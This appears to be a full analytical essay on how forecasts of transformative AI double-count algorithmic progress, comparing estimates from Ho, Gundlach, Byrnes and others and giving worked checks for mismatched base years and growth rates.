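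L = E + A/(N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better algorithms stretch parameters and data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. The preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. (The wider range of 2 to 22 months cited earlier comes from a later analysis with updated data.)

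In this formula, progress depends only on the date. The exponents α and β are the same for a recurrent network from 2014 and a transformer from 2022, so the formula can't represent an improvement that saves more compute at a larger scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with exponents that change over time, which fitted the data about equally well. They warn that their extrapolation ignores scale, and that the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs are hard to separate because developers introduced them together.

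They also estimated the size of the two large steps. Transformers reached the same loss as other designs with about 7.2 times less compute, nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The better balance between model size and data cut compute by another factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. If the second factor is three, the two steps together cut compute by a factor of about 22.

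Ho and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Without the two steps, it would be about 1,000-fold, or 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. In the earlier worked example, where physical compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, the lower rate moves the date from 2029.8 to 2030.9. Removing both steps therefore changes the date about as much as correcting a start year that is two years too early.

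### Gains that grow with scale

The effect could be much larger if the benefit of an old improvement keeps growing as developers use more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They compared a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before the transformer, with a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer that used older versions of four components. They trained all the models on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

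The researchers first removed improvements one at a time from a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Most removals made little difference. A newer activation function, the step that transforms values inside the network, saved a factor of 1.17 in compute, and newer learning-rate schedules saved less than 5%. A better placement of the normalisation step, which keeps those values in a stable range, saved a factor of nearly two. Multiplying the separate gains of the four components gives a predicted saving of a factor of 3.4 for the modern transformer over the retro one, but the measured saving was only a factor of 1.3. The improvements overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies published gains to estimate a rate of progress can count the same saving more than once.

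The gap between LSTMs and transformers grew with scale. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed about 1e15 FLOP and the LSTM 6.3 times as much. To reach 4.4, the transformer needed about 3e16 FLOP and the LSTM 26 times as much. The modern and retro transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the largest training runs of each year. They added the effect of rebalancing model size and data, which they calculated from the Chinchilla formula, and a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, taken from the literature. By 2025, when their trend for large models reaches 2e23 FLOP, the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers and the rebalancing account for 91% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, which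 is fairly close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. A revision of the paper lowers that total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

These totals are much less certain than the measurements. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, and the team extrapolated them by more than five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, since few researchers have studied how to scale them up.

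Some independent evidence supports the pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter model, in which three improvements that work at any scale together saved a factor of about 3.5 in compute. Based on the literature, Josephson estimates that large-scale improvements such as the transformer save a factor of 10 to 50 or more. But the team classified improvements partly by which models used them, and didn't test each one at several scales.

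Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) separates progress at a fixed compute scale from progress along the growing compute frontier. According to Gundlach and colleagues' original figures, algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have improved only 155-fold if every run had used 1e18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to transformers, so progress among transformers at that scale was even slower.

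### How the second count arises

The Direct Approach's curve comes from transformers alone, so its slope already reflects any advantage over LSTMs that grows with compute. The worked example's requirement of 1e32 FLOP is the compute a 2023 transformer would need, so it already accounts for the transformer's full advantage over older designs at that scale.

The rate of progress may include the same advantage. Suppose the reducible loss of an old design falls with compute C as C^(−p), and that of a new design as C^(−q), where q is larger. The compute that the new design saves is then proportional to

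C^(q/p − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so ten times more compute makes the saving from using transformers about 2.4 times larger. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the saving grows by 64% a year even with no new algorithms. They make the same point with a series of transformers that differ only in size. The efficiency of these models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

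Suppose researchers find no algorithmic improvements after 2023. In the worked example, physical compute alone then has to close the gap of seven OOMs, which takes until 2035.7. A forecaster who measures progress against LSTMs would still find algorithms improving by 64% a year and would predict 2032.1. That is 3.6 years too early, even though the base year and the start year are both 2023.

The forecaster could correct this by expressing the requirement in LSTM terms as well. The gap would grow from 7 OOMs to 9.7, because LSTMs fall further behind transformers as compute increases toward the target. Effective compute measured against LSTMs grows by 0.77 OOMs a year, so the date would again be 2035.7. The error comes from combining a requirement based on transformers with a growth rate based on LSTMs.

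Under the accounting rule, growth rates have no base year. This is correct only if an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Otherwise, a rate of progress depends on which older algorithm the researcher compares new ones with, and at what scale. A forecast should use a rate measured against the algorithm that the compute requirement is based on.

The size of this error in a real forecast depends on how researchers measured the forecast's growth rate. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the method of Ho and colleagues would show continuing progress after a single switch to transformers, only because developers kept scaling transformers up. A commenter doubts this because the data after 2018 include models with different dates and amounts of compute, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better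 at the same compute. The commenter also notes that the results are very noisy because date and compute are so closely correlated.

Ho and colleagues checked whether progress changed after particular years. They found no clear slowdown after 2018, when most of the field had access to transformers. Steady new discoveries would produce this result, but so would a growing advantage from an old discovery, so the test can't distinguish between them. They also tried fitting only the non-transformer models, which might have helped, but the estimate was too noisy to use.

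Anson Ho, the first author of that study, takes the criticism seriously in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI. Ho thinks much of the measured progress could have come from scaling up a few old innovations. Ho also thinks almost all existing estimates were misleading, both for this reason and because they didn't separate out the effect of better data. However, Ho cautions against relying on one paper that extrapolates so far.

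### Using a past rate to predict new discoveries

A forecaster can accept all of this and still use a threefold rate, because past discoveries are evidence about what researchers will discover after 2023. The field found the transformer and corrected its training advice within about five years, so it may well make changes of similar size in the next ten. A 2023 requirement doesn't include those future gains. On this view, the transformer lowers the requirement once, and the forecaster uses it again only as evidence of how often such discoveries happen.

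The same reasoning applies to gains that grow with scale. If someone finds a design that improves on the transformer in the same way the transformer improved on the LSTM, its advantage over the 2023 curve will also grow as developers use more compute. The past rate of progress, measured against LSTMs, could then be about right for future progress measured against transformers.

This reply is sound, but it assumes that large discoveries will continue. If no successor to the transformer appears, progress might continue at the rate of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues counted. Without the switch to transformers and the rebalancing, their total for 2017 to 2025 is only about 2.5-fold, or 12% a year, though they did not count better data and several other improvements. Two large steps are also a small sample. The rebalancing corrected a mistaken recommendation, and the field can repeat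 that gain only if it is making another mistake of the same size.

If a forecaster would keep the threefold rate even if they were certain that no such discovery was coming, they are counting old gains twice, unless smaller improvements can account for the whole rate.

Forethought adds that past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future rates. If some improvements only become noticeable at a certain scale, larger training runs will reveal methods that researchers couldn't have recognised before. Progress could be faster than in the past, or slower if there are fewer such methods to find.

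A steady rate can also underestimate the savings from an improvement, as with mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving from these models as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a factor of 7 at 1e22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 1e20 FLOP. Both savings grow with scale. At 1e32 FLOP, the saving could be much larger than anything researchers have measured, and the Chinchilla law leaves it out.

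### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct test would be to train models with base-year methods and with later methods, using the same amounts of compute. Any difference in performance would have to come from newer methods or data, because the older methods would also get the full benefit of scale. Repeating the test at several scales would show whether the new methods save a constant factor of compute or make performance improve faster as compute grows.

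The experiments in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) come close to this design. They combine published model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP per run, and score the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and each combination gets its own best balance of model size and data. The comparison therefore leaves out the gains from adopting the transformer and from balancing model size and data, two large steps that a requirement based on the Chinchilla law already includes.

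Algorithms and data together improved 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues found. Over the six years, better data alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models alone by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gains would again exaggerate progress, because it gives a factor of 44, while the 2025 models and data together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 15.

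The result supports a lower rate for a transformer-based requirement, but it isn't conclusive. The runs were too small to show improvements that matter only in large models. According to the article, these probably include some of the work on stability, which suggests that 1.57-fold is too low for large training runs. But careful data filtering, also according to the article, matters less for larger models because they can make use of poorer text, which suggests that 1.57-fold is too high.

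A slowdown in compute growth would be a different kind of test. If training compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs would add about 14% a year to measured progress, instead of 64%. If measured algorithmic progress mostly comes from scaling up old improvements, it should therefore slow when compute growth slows. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale.

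### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates of the rate differ by much more than the errors in start years examined so far. Ho's best guess in the essay, presented as a personal judgement, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant or a reasoning system. The essay lists other estimates, mostly for pretraining, with central values from threefold to twentyfold a year. It also reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the original estimate by Ho and colleagues could be up to nine times too fast, or could instead be too slow, because it assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time.

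Byrnes is much more sceptical. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer itself and the correction to training advice. This estimate also excludes better data, methods for handling long texts and post-training, which Byrnes considers important but hard to express as savings in compute.

The table puts several of these rates into the worked example, with compute growing 3.6-fold a year throughout.

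| Source of the rate | What it covers | Gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Learning algorithms since 2018, without data or post-training | 1.3× | 2033.5 |
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Models and data at small fixed compute, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 2032.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains over LSTMs as compute grows, 2012–2023 | 2.23× | 2030.8 |
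| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2029.8 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2027.5 |

The dates span six years, even though every row has the correct start year. The rates are not equally suited to the example. The rate from Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, is measured relative to LSTMs, while the requirement assumes 2023 algorithms. A forecaster also shouldn't take the highest rate just because it covers the most gains, since some of them may not help meet the requirement.

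Better data is a good example. Beren Millidge argues that most supposed algorithmic progress is data progress, and *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost* describes "algorithmic progress" as a misleading name for whatever remains after accounting for compute. The name doesn't affect the accounting rule, which counts better data as algorithmic progress. How researchers measured performance does matter, because developers often choose data to improve benchmark scores, while the Direct Approach needs a lower loss on human text. A tenfold gain on benchmarks may therefore lower the Direct Approach's compute requirement by much less than a factor of ten.

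Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar problem. Ho's essay describes an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the larger one's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. But a developer can't use distillation to reach a level of ability that no larger model has reached, and the first transformative model would have to do that. A rate that includes distilled models is therefore too high for this purpose.

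The same progress can also be counted both as better algorithms and as more compute. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that innovations were making training about four times as efficient each year. Byrnes suspects that this figure involves some double counting, but is not sure how Amodei arrived at it. Suppose a company buys more chips, and difficulties in connecting them reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency. But a forecaster who assumed 60% when projecting compute has already counted that improvement.

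A reader's comment on Byrnes's article lists the share of peak capacity that developers achieved in several large training runs from 2019 to 2025. The figures range from 30% to 55% and don't rise steadily. This suggests that most such engineering only kept up with larger clusters, and that a forecaster should leave it out of the algorithmic rate.

Falling training costs can cause the same confusion. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of benchmarks and cost $73 to train. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100, or 1.9-fold a year, for algorithms, engineering and data. A forecast that already includes the falling price of compute should use the 1.9-fold rate. Otherwise it counts the savings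 from cheaper hardware twice.

### Two to five years of experiments

Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of required compute allow for further development work, which makes it difficult to say which improvements they already include. In Davidson's version, experts from 2020 spend two to five years experimenting with the new amount of compute and designing a training run. The question would make little sense without some allowance like this, because nobody in 2020 had worked out how to use 1e36 FLOP.

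Researchers after 2020 did some of the work that this allowance covers. Rebalancing model size and data is a likely example, because experts from 2020 with vastly more compute and a few years to experiment would probably have found it too. If so, the 2020 requirement already includes it, and a forecaster who counts it again as progress between 2020 and 2022 will predict too early a date.

The allowance amounts to 0.24 to 0.6 OOMs at Davidson's rate of progress, or about 1 to 2.4 OOMs if algorithms improve threefold a year. If real progress after 2020 fully overlapped with the imagined experiments, the larger range would make a forecast about one to two years too early at the worked example's growth rates. The overlap is probably smaller, because researchers also spent those years on new kinds of data and post-training, which experts focused on one huge training run might not have developed.

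The allowance could also be worth more than five years of actual progress, because experts with 1e36 FLOP could test ideas at scales that no real laboratory has reached. They might find methods that are still unknown, and a forecaster would count those methods again when researchers discovered them. No single start year corrects for this. A forecaster who counts from 2020 assumes the allowance includes no later progress, and one who counts from 2025 assumes it includes all progress up to then.

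The problem is worse at larger scales, where the rebalancing saves more compute. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 7 for a run of 1e23 FLOP, but by about 10 million for a run of 1e36. A forecaster who thought a requirement of 1e36 FLOP assumed the old balance could therefore lower it by seven OOMs for this discovery alone.

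For requirements based on Bio Anchors, most of that reduction would probably be a mistake. In Cotra's formula, training data grows as P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. Data would grow only as P^0.37 under the 2020 advice, and as P under the 2022 advice. The formula is closer to the 2022 advice, although Cotra wrote it two years earlier. To decide how much credit an improvement deserves, a forecaster needs to check the assumptions behind the requirement as well as when the improvement appeared.

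### Time-horizon trends

Some forecasters extend a trend in what AI systems can do instead of estimating compute requirements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. A graph of time horizons against release dates already reflects everything that made newer models better, including larger training runs, better algorithms and better data. Adding algorithmic progress when extending this graph to a later date would count it twice.

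The error is easier to make when a forecaster converts the trend into compute. Suppose time horizons double every seven months and have to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. At the past pace that takes 5.8 years, during which physical compute grows by 3.2 OOMs at the worked example's rate. The forecaster might conclude that ten doublings require 3.2 OOMs of compute, then add threefold algorithmic progress a year and get 3.1 years. This is 2.7 years too early, because algorithms also improved over the period the trend covers. The ten doublings require about 6 OOMs of effective compute, which takes 5.8 years at the combined growth rate.

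A forecaster can legitimately adjust such a trend for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress. If they expect algorithms to improve fourfold a year instead of threefold, only the difference of 0.12 OOMs a year is new, and it makes the date about eight months earlier.

A change in compute growth is harder to allow for. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold, the ten doublings would take 9.6 years. But if part of the threefold rate came from the growing advantage of transformers, as in the calculation above, that part would also slow and the doublings would take about 13 years. The forecaster would then need to know how much past progress depended on scale, even though the original trend counted everything once.

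## How to check a forecast, and how much the error matters

A reader can check a compute-based forecast for double counting by listing its inputs and doing a few lines of arithmetic. This only tests whether the forecast's numbers are consistent with each other, so the reader doesn't need an opinion on how hard transformative AI is to build.

### Labelling the numbers

For every number in a forecast, the reader should write down its base year, whether it measures physical or effective compute, and which improvements it already includes.

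In an invented example, a forecaster in 2025 uses the Chinchilla law to estimate that transformative AI requires 1e33 FLOP. The largest training run of 2025 uses 1e26 FLOP, and affordable compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. The forecaster assumes that algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year from 2020 until they are five OOMs better than in 2020. By 2025 they have added 2.5 OOMs, which brings effective compute to about 3e28 FLOP, 4.5 OOMs short of the requirement. Compute and algorithms together add one OOM a year, so the forecast date is 2029.5.

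| Number | Base year | Kind of compute | Improvements it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 1e33 FLOP | 2022 | Effective | Methods and data of the Chinchilla runs |
| Training run of 1e26 FLOP | None | Physical | None |
| Compute growth of 0.5 OOMs a year | None | Physical | Higher spending, cheaper chips |
| Algorithmic growth of 0.5 OOMs a year, from 2020 | 2020 | Effective | Better methods and data |
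| Ceiling of five OOMs | 2020 | Effective | All gains after 2020 |

The second column shows the mismatch between 2022 and 2020. The last column takes more work, because forecasters often don't say what a growth rate covers. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending, and any one improvement should raise only one of these factors. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra's forecast of compute prices includes gains from lower numerical precision and better use of memory, which someone measuring algorithmic progress could easily count too.

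When a label is missing or doubtful, it helps to ask whether the same calculation would have given a different answer a few years later. The Chinchilla law would have, because newer training runs would have changed its constants. The answer is less clear for parts of Bio Anchors. In a comment that Scott Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that Cotra judged how far machines fall short of brains partly by comparing things like dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

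If Schneider-Joseph is right, that part of the requirement has no real base year, and adjusting it by a year or two would be false precision. But Cotra's other inputs, including the constants for training data, come from the machine learning of the time. A forecaster who shares Schneider-Joseph's doubt should widen the range of requirements and keep 2020 as the base year for the whole estimate.

### Restating the forecast in another year

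The next step is to convert every requirement to the same year and measure both algorithmic progress and its ceiling from that year. The invented forecast has only one requirement, so the simplest choice is 2022. Algorithms had already improved by one of their five possible OOMs by then, which leaves a ceiling of four. Algorithmic progress reaches that ceiling in 2030, when effective compute is about 3e32 FLOP. Growth in physical compute alone covers the remaining half OOM in another year, so the corrected date is 2031.0.

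A reader can check for mismatched base years by converting each number in the forecast from its labelled year to a single new base year, then running the forecast again. If the original numbers shared a base year, the predicted date will stay the same, because the conversion only changes the units.

| Version of the forecast | Requirement (FLOP) | Progress starts | Ceiling from then (OOMs) | Date |
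|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1e33 | 2020 | 5 | 2029.5 |
| As written, restated for 2025 | 3e31 | 2025 | 2.5 | 2031.0 |
| Corrected | 1e33 | 2022 | 4 | 2031.0 |
| Corrected, restated for 2020 | 1e34 | 2020 | 5 | 2031.0 |

The corrected forecast passes this check, but the original fails because restating it for 2025 moves the date by a year and a half. The start year accounts for one year of that shift, and the ceiling accounts for the other half year.

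An easy mistake in this test is to assume that the requirement has the same base year as the rest of the forecast and convert it from 2020. The requirement then falls by 2.5 OOMs instead of 1.5, to 3e30 FLOP, and the restated forecast gives 2029.5 again. The mismatch remains because every number has moved by the same five years.

The test also can't detect an estimate labeled with the wrong algorithm year. If the forecaster had mistakenly described the 1e33 as a requirement with 2020 algorithms, every restatement would have given the same date, 2029.5.

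### Placing a known model

To catch a wrong label, the reader has to check the forecast against outside data, such as a model's published training compute and performance. The reader works out the model's effective compute by the forecast's own rules and checks whether the forecast gives roughly the right performance.

Chinchilla is a good choice for the invented forecast. DeepMind trained it in 2022 with about 5.9e23 FLOP. A forecast that counts progress from 2020 multiplies this by ten, to 5.9e24. The Chinchilla curve gives a reducible loss of about 0.16 at that amount and about 0.23 at the compute DeepMind used. The forecast therefore predicts much better performance than Chinchilla achieved, however the forecaster labelled the requirement.

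The test works best with a model from the base year, because its effective compute should equal its physical compute. With a later model, a mismatch could also come from a wrong rate of progress. If the curve's predictions are off by 0.04, or about 2% of the total loss, the test can't detect an error smaller than about half an OOM, which is one year of progress in this forecast.

Bio Anchors doesn't predict a loss, so forecasters have to compare it with what models can do. John Crox put the best systems of late 2024 at about 1e27 effective FLOP relative to 2022 algorithms. At threefold progress a year, that is 9e27 relative to 2020, almost exactly the median requirement of Cotra's lifetime anchor. Those systems were not transformative, so a forecaster using Bio Anchors now should lower the probability of requirements around 1e28 FLOP. Someone who skipped the conversion would think the systems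 were still an OOM short and might leave the probability unchanged.

### Forecast growth and measured growth

A base-year mismatch typically moves a forecast date by a year or two, but wrong growth rates have moved published forecasts much further. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured growth was 10.7-fold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the gap to algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than 1.3-fold.

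The 3.6 figure needs checking because the article also gives it as the measured growth of physical compute alone, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. It is also higher than Cotra's own inputs imply for the years after 2025. Cotra's rates for spending, prices and algorithms, as listed by the Forecasting Research Institute, together give growth of 2.1- to 2.6-fold a year. Crox's starting figure for Davidson's model was also about 2.5-fold.

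The forecasts were therefore probably further from the measured rate than the article suggests. Algorithms would also explain less of the gap, with physical compute explaining the rest. Measured in OOMs, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7, but just under 60% of the difference between 2.5 and 10.7.

The article attributes the shortfall in Cotra's algorithmic rate to the evidence used, which came from image classification, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Cotra also adjusted the rate downward, but that explains less than a third of the shortfall, since even the unadjusted evidence implies progress of only 1.7-fold a year.

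The error's effect on the forecast date is harder to estimate, because the 13-year shift in Davidson's model, from 2043 to 2030, also reflects the lower compute requirement that Crox used. The new growth rates alone brought the date forward by five to six years.

Bio Anchors sets a ceiling on algorithmic progress, which algorithms reach under the medium-horizon hypothesis about three years before the predicted date of 2043. Raising the rate of progress to threefold a year makes them reach the ceiling in 2026 but leaves the predicted date unchanged. Removing the ceiling as well moves the date to about 2032. The article's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close is therefore true only if the correction includes removing the ceiling. With the faster rate and no ceiling, using a 2022 requirement while counting progress from 2020 would move the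 date by 1.3 years, compared with 11 years for the correction itself.

Forecasts of spending can matter even more. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced the growth inputs of the Direct Approach with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The experts' forecasts moved the median date from 2036 to 2052, and those of the superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, moved it to 2065. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%.

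These shifts of 16 and 29 years overstate how much uncertainty is reasonable now. The superforecasters' median forecast for the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right, OpenAI had already spent more than that when the superforecasters made their forecast.

Even a revision to today's prices can be as large as a typical base-year error. In 2022 Cotra raised the FLOP that a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18, almost an OOM, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. Double counting two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year produces an error of about the same size, ninefold.

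### Is one order of magnitude just noise?

Barnett's distribution for the compute requirement has a standard deviation of three OOMs, and the Bio Anchors distribution covers more than 20 OOMs. A critic could reasonably say that one more OOM isn't worth worrying about when the requirement is this uncertain.

However, uncertainty spreads the probability in both directions, while double counting shifts all of it towards earlier dates. In the worked example above, with Barnett's standard deviation, the chance of reaching the requirement by the start of 2028 is 27%. Counting progress from 2020 raises it to 44%. With a standard deviation of six OOMs, the chance would rise from 38% to 47%. The critic is right that a wider distribution makes the error less important, but nine percentage points is still a noticeable change.

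Averaging forecasts also doesn't remove a bias they share. If ten forecasters make independent errors of about three OOMs each, the error in their average is about one OOM. But if all ten also count 1.43 OOMs of false progress, their average contains the full 1.43, which is larger than the remaining independent error. Real forecasts share methods and data, so their other errors shrink more slowly, and averaging a few related models won't reduce them to the size of the bias.

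Double counting may also offset mistakes in the other direction, but only by luck and only at one date. Many older forecasts assumed algorithmic progress that was too slow, so counting some progress twice would have made them more accurate. In the worked example, the error from counting from 2020 cancels the error from assuming 2.1-fold progress. But if there is no ceiling, the same two errors make the date about half a year too early for a requirement of 1e29 FLOP and just over half a year too late for 1e36. A forecaster with a distribution of requirements would therefore get the right median but the wrong spread.

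The offset is also unlikely to last, because forecasters update their estimates of the rate of progress far more often than they revisit the start year.

Converting a requirement takes a rate of algorithmic progress, and researchers disagree about that rate. Often no conversion is needed, because a forecaster with a single requirement can count algorithmic progress from its base year. When one is needed, the forecaster can report the result under several rates. The table shows these results for the invented forecast, without its ceiling.

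| Algorithmic progress per year | Date counted from 2022 | Date counted from 2020 | Shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2035.8 | 2035.5 | 0.4 |
| 2× | 2032.6 | 2031.9 | 0.8 |
| 3× | 2030.7 | 2029.7 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 2027.7 | 2026.3 | 1.3 |

The choice of rate for algorithmic progress moves the correct date by about eight years, so it deserves much more attention than the start year. Double counting always makes the date too early, by an amount that varies by less than a year across the same rates. At tenfold progress, the double-counted forecast gives a date in early 2026, which has already passed.

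### Where a year or two matters

The error matters most to people who expect transformative AI soon. In December 2026, the worked example's correct date of 2029.8 is a little under three years away, while counting progress from 2020 gives 2028.4, about a year and a half away. The two dates would give different answers to someone deciding whether a three-year research project could finish in time. The original Bio Anchors forecast assumed much slower algorithmic progress, so the error would have shifted it by less than a year. That would hardly have mattered to its readers, since the median was around 2050.

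An error of this size is worth correcting, because forecasters who build current models already make adjustments just as large. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model of how AI could come to automate AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, moved its median by about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

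Slower growth in compute would make the error larger, and growth may slow soon. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Developers would reach that limit around 2027. Unless they used more chips to compensate, growth in physical compute would then fall from 3.6-fold to about 2.6-fold a year, and the 1.43 OOMs of false progress in the worked example would equal 1.6 years instead of 1.4. The larger shifts, of two to five years, would require spending to level off as well.

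The error can also distort comparisons between models, because their dates are now fairly close together. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2034 for GATE and medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s for versions of Davidson's model with newer data. A mismatch of one or two years in either could account for much of the gap between them, or hide a real disagreement. The new AI Futures model also puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, mostly because it models automated research differently. Anyone comparing two such forecasts should first put their compute requirements on the same base year. Otherwise they may mistake a difference in base years for a disagreement about automation.
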